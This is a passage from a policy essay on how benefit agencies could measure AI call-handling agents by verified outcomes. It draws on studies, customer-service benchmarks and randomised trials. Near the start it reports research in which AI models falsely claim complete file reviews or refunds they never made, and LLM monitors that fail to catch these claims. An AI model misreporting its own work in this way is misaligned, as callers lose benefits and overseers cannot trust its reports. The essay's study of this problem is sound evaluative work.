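| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

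When a model missed files, its report was misleading 80% of the time. Models that falsely reported a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that read every file.

Reviewing files is very different from answering a benefits line. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied a closer match, 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families. The models could change bookings, orders and accounts in a database, so Advani could compare what they told the customer with what they had done. In one type of failure, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that doesn't exist.

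Such false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. Because most conversations succeeded, they occurred in about one conversation in ten for each. At the same rate, one caller in ten to a benefits line might be wrongly told that their new bank details were on file. Newer models may do better, and a fixed-answer system like DWP's is less able to invent a result because staff write its replies.

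Advani also tested whether other language models could catch the false claims by reading the conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of the five scored above 0.65, even with a full description of the task. They tended to classify a claim as true when the closing message sounded confident. A much simpler program that counted words and phrases scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Zendesk's check may be better than the ones Advani tested, but it too reads only the text of the conversation.

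Neither study proves that training caused the false claims. Smyth and colleagues cite other recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results that score well, can teach it to favour apparent completion over honesty. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), researchers first taught a small model to report some of its failures on route-finding puzzles, then trained it further with rewards for the outcome alone. They found that the model's reporting of failures was unstable under reinforcement learning, so a supplier can't assume that honesty taught early in training will last.

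Training on user ratings could create a similar problem on a benefits line, because people may rate a confident wrong answer as highly as a correct one. Suppliers that use such ratings should check them against audited answers.

### What the evidence proves for benefit lines

| Claim | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | HMRC chose to end some calls, and MPs accused it of letting its phone service fail, which it denied | Proof that anyone wanted entitled people to go without benefits |
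| Incentive | Canada's staff scoring, DWP's savings from deflection, and Indiana's small penalties | Most current contracts and internal targets |
| Effect | Wu and Meyer's finding that enrolment fell when Indiana automated its service | Proof that the rewards, and not lost documents or untrained staff, caused the fall |

The incentive to turn people away is well established, but it would be unfair to infer that agencies intend to do so, since every organisation with a phone line wants shorter queues and lower costs. The lack of proof that the incentive has this effect matters more, because an agency can't know whether to change a target until it knows what the target does. It could find out by introducing a containment target in some call centres before others, then comparing their audited answers and benefit awards.

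### The case for containment

The strongest argument for containment is that queues turn people away too. Analysts found that Indiana's old system made people take more than two million unnecessary trips to its offices a year. In Missouri, people lost food assistance because nobody answered the interview line. A caller who only wants to know when their pension will arrive gains nothing by waiting an hour for a person, and holds up someone who does need one.

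Suppose 1,000 people call a line whose staff can answer 500 calls and settle every call they answer. Automation then takes 300 of the simpler calls and settles 270, or 90%.

| | Settled by automation | Settled by staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Automation, same number of staff | 270 | 500 | 770 |
| Automation, with staff cut by 300 calls' worth of work | 270 | 200 | 470 |

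If the agency keeps its staff, 270 more people get help, even though automation fails 30 callers. If it cuts staff in proportion to the calls that automation takes, fewer people get help than before. The containment rate is the same in both cases. Whether automation frees staff for hard cases therefore depends on what the agency does with the savings, and an agency that claims this benefit should publish its staffing alongside its containment rate.

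Angselius Schönbeck accepts that containment rates were a reasonable measure for early phone systems, which were meant only to relieve staff of simple calls, but objects to using the same measure for software that can now take on much harder problems.

### When higher containment helps citizens

More containment is likely to help callers when a mistake would do little harm, the agency's records confirm the result, and a person is easy to reach.

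Questions about payment dates, for example, are low-risk because the software can read the date from the record, and a caller who hears the wrong one will usually find out within days. A mistaken refusal is much riskier, so software should not refuse a caller without offering the chance to file a claim or speak to a person who can check.

Confirmation of a transaction has to come from the record, not from the software's closing words. After a change of address, the system could read the saved address back from the case file and send a receipt. Advani's telecom tasks give this kind of check some support. The simulated customer could verify what had happened, and false claims fell to 3% of failures. But the tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani calls for tests in more settings before attributing the drop to the check.

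Callers have an easy route to a person if they can ask for one at any point and soon reach someone with the authority to help. If the wait is two hours, many people will settle for whatever the software tells them. A high containment rate is more convincing when the queue for staff is short, because the callers who stayed with the software had a real alternative.

### How common remedies can go wrong

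Agencies often add a satisfaction score to balance a containment target, but the score depends on who gets the survey. In the 1,000-call example, suppose 135 of the 150 people who completed a transaction are satisfied, along with 180 of the other 450 whose calls ended in automation. The score is 90% if the survey goes only to the first group and 53% if all 600 people answer it.

In Indiana, the "customer" in IBM's annual satisfaction survey was the state. In October 2008 the director of the division responsible for benefits gave IBM mostly 9s and 10s out of 10, but the state cancelled the contract a year later.

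A guaranteed option to speak to a person is harder to fake, but an agency can still weaken it. The software might ask three more questions before it accepts the request, or transfer the caller to someone who can only take a message. Under terms like Fin's, the supplier loses its fee when a caller asks for a person, so it has a reason not to advertise the option. To guard against this, the agency can measure the time from the caller's first request to when they reach someone who can deal with the matter, and count the callers who give up before then.

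Penalties for repeat calls give the supplier a reason to get the answer right, but also to discourage people from calling again, as some English councils did. Short time limits, such as the 48 or 72 hours that Angselius Schönbeck suggests, also make the penalty easy to avoid on a benefits line.

The penalty for a repeat call has to be larger than the fee for a contained one. If a supplier earns $0.99 for a contained call and loses $0.50 when the caller returns, it still makes $0.49 from a failure. The contract should also let the agency terminate after repeated failures, even if the supplier has paid every penalty. Indiana's contract with IBM included that right, and IBM might have won their lawsuit without it.

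Another option, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is to pay the supplier a fixed fee and use containment only to plan how many staff the line needs. The supplier would then gain nothing extra when a caller gives up, but it would also gain nothing extra from improving the software. The agency would therefore need another way to notice if the supplier had stopped trying.

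## How can resolution be measured by what the citizen receives?

An agency that stops paying its supplier for containment still needs to know whether the software works. The most direct way is to sample calls, work out what each person needed, and check whether they got it. A call counts as a verified resolution if the answer was correct and the case record shows that the agency settled the matter properly.

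### From a call to a verified resolution

The agency starts by recording why each person called, which DWP's platform already does to route calls. Then, before anyone looks at results, the agency writes down the correct outcome for each type of inquiry and where evidence of that outcome would appear.

| Inquiry | The answer | Case record after 30 days | Case record after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
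| General rules | Gives the right rule and any exception that applies to this caller | Usually nothing to check | Usually nothing to check |
| Status of a claim | Matches the record on the day of the call | Any missing document has arrived | The agency has made a decision |
| A change to report | Confirms the change and gives a receipt | The new details apply from the right date | Every payment since then is correct |
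| A new claim | Names the right benefit and how to claim it | A valid claim has the earliest date the rules allow | The agency has decided the claim on its merits |
| A disputed decision | Gives the deadline and the way to challenge | The challenge arrived in time | The agency has looked at the case again |

A correct "you are not entitled" still counts as a success, provided the checker knows enough about the person to be sure.

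Different problems show up at the two dates. A lost change of address should be visible within a month, but a wrong payment, or a refusal because someone missed an interview, may take longer to appear. Some decisions take more than 90 days, and the checker then has to judge whether the case has got as far as it should have.

The sample has to include people who gave up. *This is AI speaking* (Maher, 2025) describes an 86-year-old veteran who phoned Uniting NSW.ACT, an Australian care provider, to cancel a home visit. The AI agent kept insisting on a customer number he didn't have, and he hung up. Uniting has since changed the system to pass such callers to a person. A sample of identified callers would leave him out, so the agency should also ring back some of the people who hung up and ask what they wanted.

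The supplier and the managers of the phone line both gain from a good result, so someone else should choose the sample and check it.

The agency should count serious errors separately. If the software answers 99 questions about payment dates correctly and wrongly tells one disabled caller that she can't claim, a resolution rate of 99% is accurate but doesn't show how much harm the one error did. The agency should decide in advance which errors it considers harmful, such as a mistaken refusal, a missed appeal deadline, or a change that the software confirmed but never saved. It should then publish how many the checkers found and how they harmed the people affected.

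A small sample can easily miss rare errors. If 150 randomly chosen calls contain no harmful error, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. On a line that takes 600,000 calls a month, that would be 12,000 calls with a harmful error each month. It is also worth searching complaints and successful appeals for these errors.

### The 1,000 calls, checked against the record

In the running example, 600 of 1,000 calls to a benefits line ended in the automated system. Of those 600 callers, 180 contacted the agency again within 14 days and 420 did not. Suppose the agency checks a random 100 of the 420 and finds that the original call correctly settled the matter for 60 of them. It also checks 50 of the 180 and finds that the original call settled the question for 10 of them, most of whom had called again about something new.

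The agency shouldn't just pool the two samples, because the result would depend on how many it happened to take from each group. If it had checked 75 people from each and found the same success rates, the pooled figure would be 40%. It should instead weight each result by the number of callers it represents:

Verified resolution = (420 × 60/100 + 180 × 10/50) ÷ 600 = (252 + 36) ÷ 600 = 48%

The software therefore settled an estimated 288 matters, which is 48% of contained calls and about 29% of all calls.

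The margin of error combines the uncertainty in the two samples. The people who didn't return make up 0.7 of the contained callers and those who did make up 0.3, so for 95% confidence the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.7² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.3² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points

The true rate is probably between 40.5% and 55.5% of contained calls, or roughly 24% to 33% of all calls. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty because the agency checked a quarter of the callers. Correcting for that would cut the margin to about 6.5 points, but the correction would make almost no difference on a real line with hundreds of thousands of calls.

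| What the agency could publish | Successes | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 600 | 60% |
| Containment without return | 420 | 42% |
| Resolution, silence counts | 400 | 40% |
| Verified resolution | 288 | 29% |
| Resolution, only confirmed transactions | 150 | 15% |

The strictest ordinary measure is also wrong because it leaves out everyone who got a good answer and simply hung up, which in this example is about half of the successes.

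By the check's estimate, 312 contained callers did not have their matter settled, and 168 of them never called back. An agency that looked only at repeat calls would miss more than half of the unsettled cases.

Some cases will be impossible to classify. Suppose 10 of the 40 apparent failures among people who didn't return were unknown, because the caller had asked a general question and nobody could reach them afterwards. If all 10 had been settled, the rate would be 55% instead of 48%. The agency should publish both figures, because if it dropped the unknown cases, it would be assuming that they had turned out like the rest.

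The 29% covers only calls the software finished by itself. The other 400 callers went to staff, and the agency would need to check a sample of those calls to estimate the rate for the whole line. Until it does, that rate could be anywhere from 29% to 69%.

### Sending some callers straight to staff at random

Verified resolution doesn't show whether the same people would have done better with an adviser. The agency can find out by extending the random comparison already suggested for repeat calls.

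Among callers who want to make a new claim, for example, the system would send a few at random straight to staff and leave the rest with the software. The agency would then compare the two groups' case records after 30 and 90 days. Because the system assigns callers at random, the groups should differ only in how the agency handled their calls, apart from chance differences, which are small in a large sample.

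The three outcomes that matter most are awards, procedural denials and underpayments. The first two are already in the case records. Underpayments are harder to find because an underpaid claimant's record usually looks normal, so specialists would have to recalculate a sample of awards in each group. They should also check that the people with awards qualify, since a higher award rate could come from mistakes in claimants' favour.

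The Los Angeles experiment with a call-in line for food assistance interviews is a good template. Giannella and colleagues gave each applicant with access to the line a unique number to call, so they could link every call to a case.

Only 53% of the people with access called, so the overall rise in approvals of 6.2 percentage points understates the effect on callers, which was 11.9 points. A trial of an AI agent would face the same dilution, because some callers in each group will hang up before getting help. The agency must still count them in their original group. Otherwise, it would be comparing people who persisted with the software to people who persisted with staff, and the two groups may be very different.

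A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the two groups. The first three rows below use rates from Los Angeles, where about a third of applicants did not receive benefits because of a missed interview in 2019. The rates for underpayments are invented.

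| Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Approvals within 30 days rise from 48.9% to 55.1% | 1,000 |
| Approvals within five months rise from 55% to 57.2% | 8,000 |
| Refusals for a missed interview fall from 33% to 30% | 3,800 |
| Underpayments fall from 10% to 7% of awards | 1,400 |

An agency with few staff to spare can assign fewer callers to staff than to the software. If it sent a tenth of callers to staff, it could detect the 2.2-point difference with about 4,400 callers in the staff group and 40,000 in the software group. An agency that takes a million calls a month could enroll that many fairly quickly, even for one type of inquiry.

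In Los Angeles, people who applied again went through the lottery again, so some of the comparison group later got access to the line, which probably made the long-term effect look smaller. A phone trial should keep each person in the same group every time they call. Callers who go straight to staff could also lengthen the queue for everyone else. The Los Angeles researchers found no clear sign of harm to applicants without access, but their estimate ranged from a fall of 3.9 points in approvals to a rise of 0.8, so they could have missed a sizeable effect.

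The answer would also depend on how well the agency staffs its phones. Callers in Los Angeles waited an average of 2.5 minutes. If advisers took two hours to pick up, the software might compare well with them even if it were poor.

Callers whose payments have stopped, who face an imminent deadline or who seem at risk of harm should go straight to staff instead of being randomly assigned. Everyone else must keep the right to ask for a person, even though this makes the comparison less clear. No trial should give people information the agency knows to be wrong. An independent ethics board should approve the plan, and the agency should announce it publicly and set a level of harm at which it will stop the trial. Asking every caller for consent would add another step at which people could drop out, so an ethics board might accept a public notice and an easy way to opt out instead, as long as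 neither group gets less than the normal service.

### Testing software against a database before launch

Agencies would rather find problems before claimants do. Researchers have developed tests that judge an AI agent by what it changes in a database, not by how convincing it sounds.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best known of these tests and was created at Sierra, the company that sells AI agents priced by outcome. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent can look up and change records but has to follow a written policy. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can't do both, she will settle for whichever saves her more money. The agent passes only if the return is the sole change to the database and its messages include the two amounts she asked about.

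The same idea would work for benefits. A simulated claimant might report that her partner moved in on 3 March, and the agent would pass if it updated the household record to show him living there from that date and changed nothing else.

Yao and colleagues also run each task several times. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, but its pass^4 is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%.

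| Test | When | Model | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | – |
| Shop, airline and telecoms | 2026 | Leading models | Above 80% | – |
| Bank | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Bank | Later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Bank | December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the bank test, which is the closest to benefits work. The agent has to find its instructions in 698 documents, and a typical task draws on about 19 of them, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. The December score comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where two other models also passed just over half of the tasks. The best score has doubled in nine months, but an agent at that level would still leave the record wrong or the request unfinished about half the time.

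If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, it would succeed on all four attempts only 2% of the time. It did so on 20.6% of tasks, which means that it handles some tasks reliably and almost always fails others. An agency that found a similar pattern could automate the inquiries its software reliably gets right and send the rest to staff.

Phone calls are harder for AI agents than text. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, published in March 2026, describes tests in which a simulated caller with an accent rings from a noisy café on a poor connection. Voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks under these conditions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they reply. When voice agents failed, it was most often because they misheard a name or email address and couldn't confirm the caller's identity. By May, voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't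 reason before they reply, according to Victor Barres, who helped build the benchmark.

A database check can give wrong results if its answer key contains errors. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Sierra has since corrected many tasks. The check can also miss bad conduct when the final record is correct. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass after returning an item without the customer's permission. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a newer test that also checks the dialogue and looks for forbidden side effects, such as a change to someone's insurance cover while the agent deals with their claim.

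None of these tests is about benefits. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks with the help of a language model and found none that met all its criteria for public bodies, which include realistic public-sector tasks and reporting on cost and fairness. Vals AI's food assistance benchmark is about benefits, but it scores answers rather than changes to a case.

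### What simulated callers miss

Simulated customers are easier for an AI agent to help than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulators tended to give all their details at once and stay polite. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. People also got angry when things went wrong. The difference could be larger on a benefits line, because the study's participants were acting out a task and did not depend on the result to pay their rent.

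People's judgments of success also differed from the results of the database check. They judged a third of the conversations that passed the check to be failures or only partial successes. An agent can pass by correctly refusing a request, for example, and the score doesn't distinguish this from giving the customer what they wanted. Of the conversations that failed the check, people considered 71% successful. Some had probably found a reasonable solution that the answer key didn't allow. Others may have believed an agent that got the record wrong, since they couldn't see the database. Neither the caller's opinion nor the final record is enough alone, so verified resolution also requires checking the answer.

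The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate moved from 67% to 76%. *UserProxyBench* (2026) proposes scoring the simulated user separately from the agent. A simpler safeguard is for the agency to repeat some of the tests with real claimants and pay them for their time.

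### Who the average leaves out

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of real people in the United States, who all typed the same requests to the same agent, GPT-4o. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, although that group included only 22 speakers of the vernacular. An agency that published only the average completion rate would not have known about these gaps. GPT-4o is much older than the models now in use, so the gaps may have changed.

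An average can hide a larger gap on a benefits line. Suppose 480 of the 600 contained callers have internet access at home and 120 don't.

| Contained callers | Number | Matters settled | Verified resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| With internet access | 480 | 259 | 54% |
| Without internet access | 120 | 29 | 24% |
| All | 600 | 288 | 48% |

If the agency saw only the 48%, it might improve its web pages, which would not help the people it serves worst. With the split, the agency can see that directions to a website are useless to many of these people and send them to staff instead.

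Language and disability matter for similar reasons. Someone who speaks little English may accept an answer they haven't understood, and someone whose speech is affected by a stroke may fail the identity check and never get an answer. These callers may also be more likely to need the benefit, so a service could have a high average resolution rate and still fail many of the people the programme exists for.

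A sample of 150 calls is too small to split by group. It would include only about 30 people without internet access, and the 24% figure for them would have a margin of about 15 points either way. Checking around 70 of them would reduce the margin to 10 points, so the agency should check extra people from small groups and weight the results, as with repeat callers. It may already have a claimant's preferred language and disability on file, and it can ask about internet access when it follows up. The split will leave out callers who hang up before the software identifies them, so the agency should report their number alongside it.

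### What governments require

American and British rules both require agencies to measure how well they serve people, but neither set follows people to the benefit decision.

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025) requires designated federal services, those that affect the most people, to survey users after a transaction and report the results every quarter. An agency that runs only one survey should place it "at or near the completion of the service journey". For a benefit claim, that could be after the decision, which is better than at the end of a phone call. But a survey at that point would miss people who gave up halfway through the claim.

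The survey also measures people's opinions, not whether the answer was right. *Requirements for transforming federal customer experience and service delivery* lists the prompts, which ask whether the interaction increased the person's trust in the agency, what made the difference, and whether they want to add anything. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, a law passed in January 2025 requires OMB to set government-wide performance measures. OMB could add one based on correct decisions.

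British online services have to publish a completion rate, which is the number of transactions users finish divided by the number they start. *Measuring completion rate*, the official guidance, counts an application as complete once the user submits it, whether or not it succeeds. It excludes general advice and enquiries, so the rate doesn't cover most of what a benefits chatbot does.

The guidance also excludes people who leave after failing an eligibility test from the completion rate. Suppose 100 people take such a test, and 40 of them leave because a faulty question wrongly turns them away. If 54 of the other 60 submit a claim, the completion rate is 90%, although only 54 of the original 100 applied. The exclusion makes sense when the test is right, but it also leaves out everyone who left because of a wrong answer.

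British officials have known for years that these figures are limited. *How good is your service?* (2015), a government design blog post, said that measuring completion with a final "Done" page wasn't working. *Data you must publish* describes the compulsory measures as a minimum and tells services to collect more data to find out whether they meet users' needs.

Recent AI pilots have gone further on accuracy, but they also don't measure what the citizen receives. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust in its GOV.UK Chat pilots, which drew 26,000 questions from more than 10,000 people. Canada's AI Answers combines scoring by human experts with scoring by AI. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) describes the British approach to new projects as test and learn. The agentic assistant that Anthropic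 is building for GOV.UK will likewise be piloted before any wider launch. That pilot would be a good time to introduce random routing, because once everyone uses the assistant, no comparison group is left.

### Objections

Linking calls to case records raises a privacy concern. According to Canada.ca, AI Answers blocks personal information from its chats. This protects users, but it also means that nobody can use the chat record to find out whether they later claimed a benefit. Blocking this information is sensible for a service that answers general questions, and the agency can still invite a few users to take part in a follow-up. When the agency has already identified a caller by phone, it holds both the call and the case record and can link them. It can limit the intrusion by reading only the sampled files and deleting the link afterwards. It should also promise not to use the checks to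 look for fraud, or people with complicated circumstances may stop calling.

The cost is modest for a large agency. Cutting the margin of error from 7.5 points to 3 would take about 940 checks. Assuming each check takes about an hour of staff time and costs £30, repeating them every quarter would cost around £113,000 a year. That is roughly 3.5% of the £3.25 million or so a year that DWP expects to pay for its next phone platform. A small local office could check 150 cases a year and accept a less precise result.

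A manager who has to fix problems this week can fairly object to waiting 90 days for case outcomes. The agency can therefore check answers within days, publish the results as an early warning, and add the case outcomes when they arrive.

It is harder to tell whether the call caused the outcome. A claimant may get perfect advice and still lose the claim because a doctor never sent a report, or get bad advice and still win because a neighbour helped. Checkers can partly account for this by judging the call on what the agency controlled. If the software named the missing document and the deadline, and the claimant could reasonably have sent it, the call shouldn't count as a failure. Checkers will still have to guess in some cases, and an agency that wants to know what the software caused needs the random comparison. The effects may also extend beyond the award. Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2025)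 linked the Los Angeles experiment to credit records and found that applicants with access to the interview line were less likely to have fallen behind on a debt.

Many calls have no benefit at stake. If someone asks when an office opens, a correct answer fully resolves the call, and a 90-day check of their case would be a waste. The agency needs to check only a few such calls. A question about savings limits needs the full check, even if it sounds just as simple, because the caller may be deciding whether to claim.
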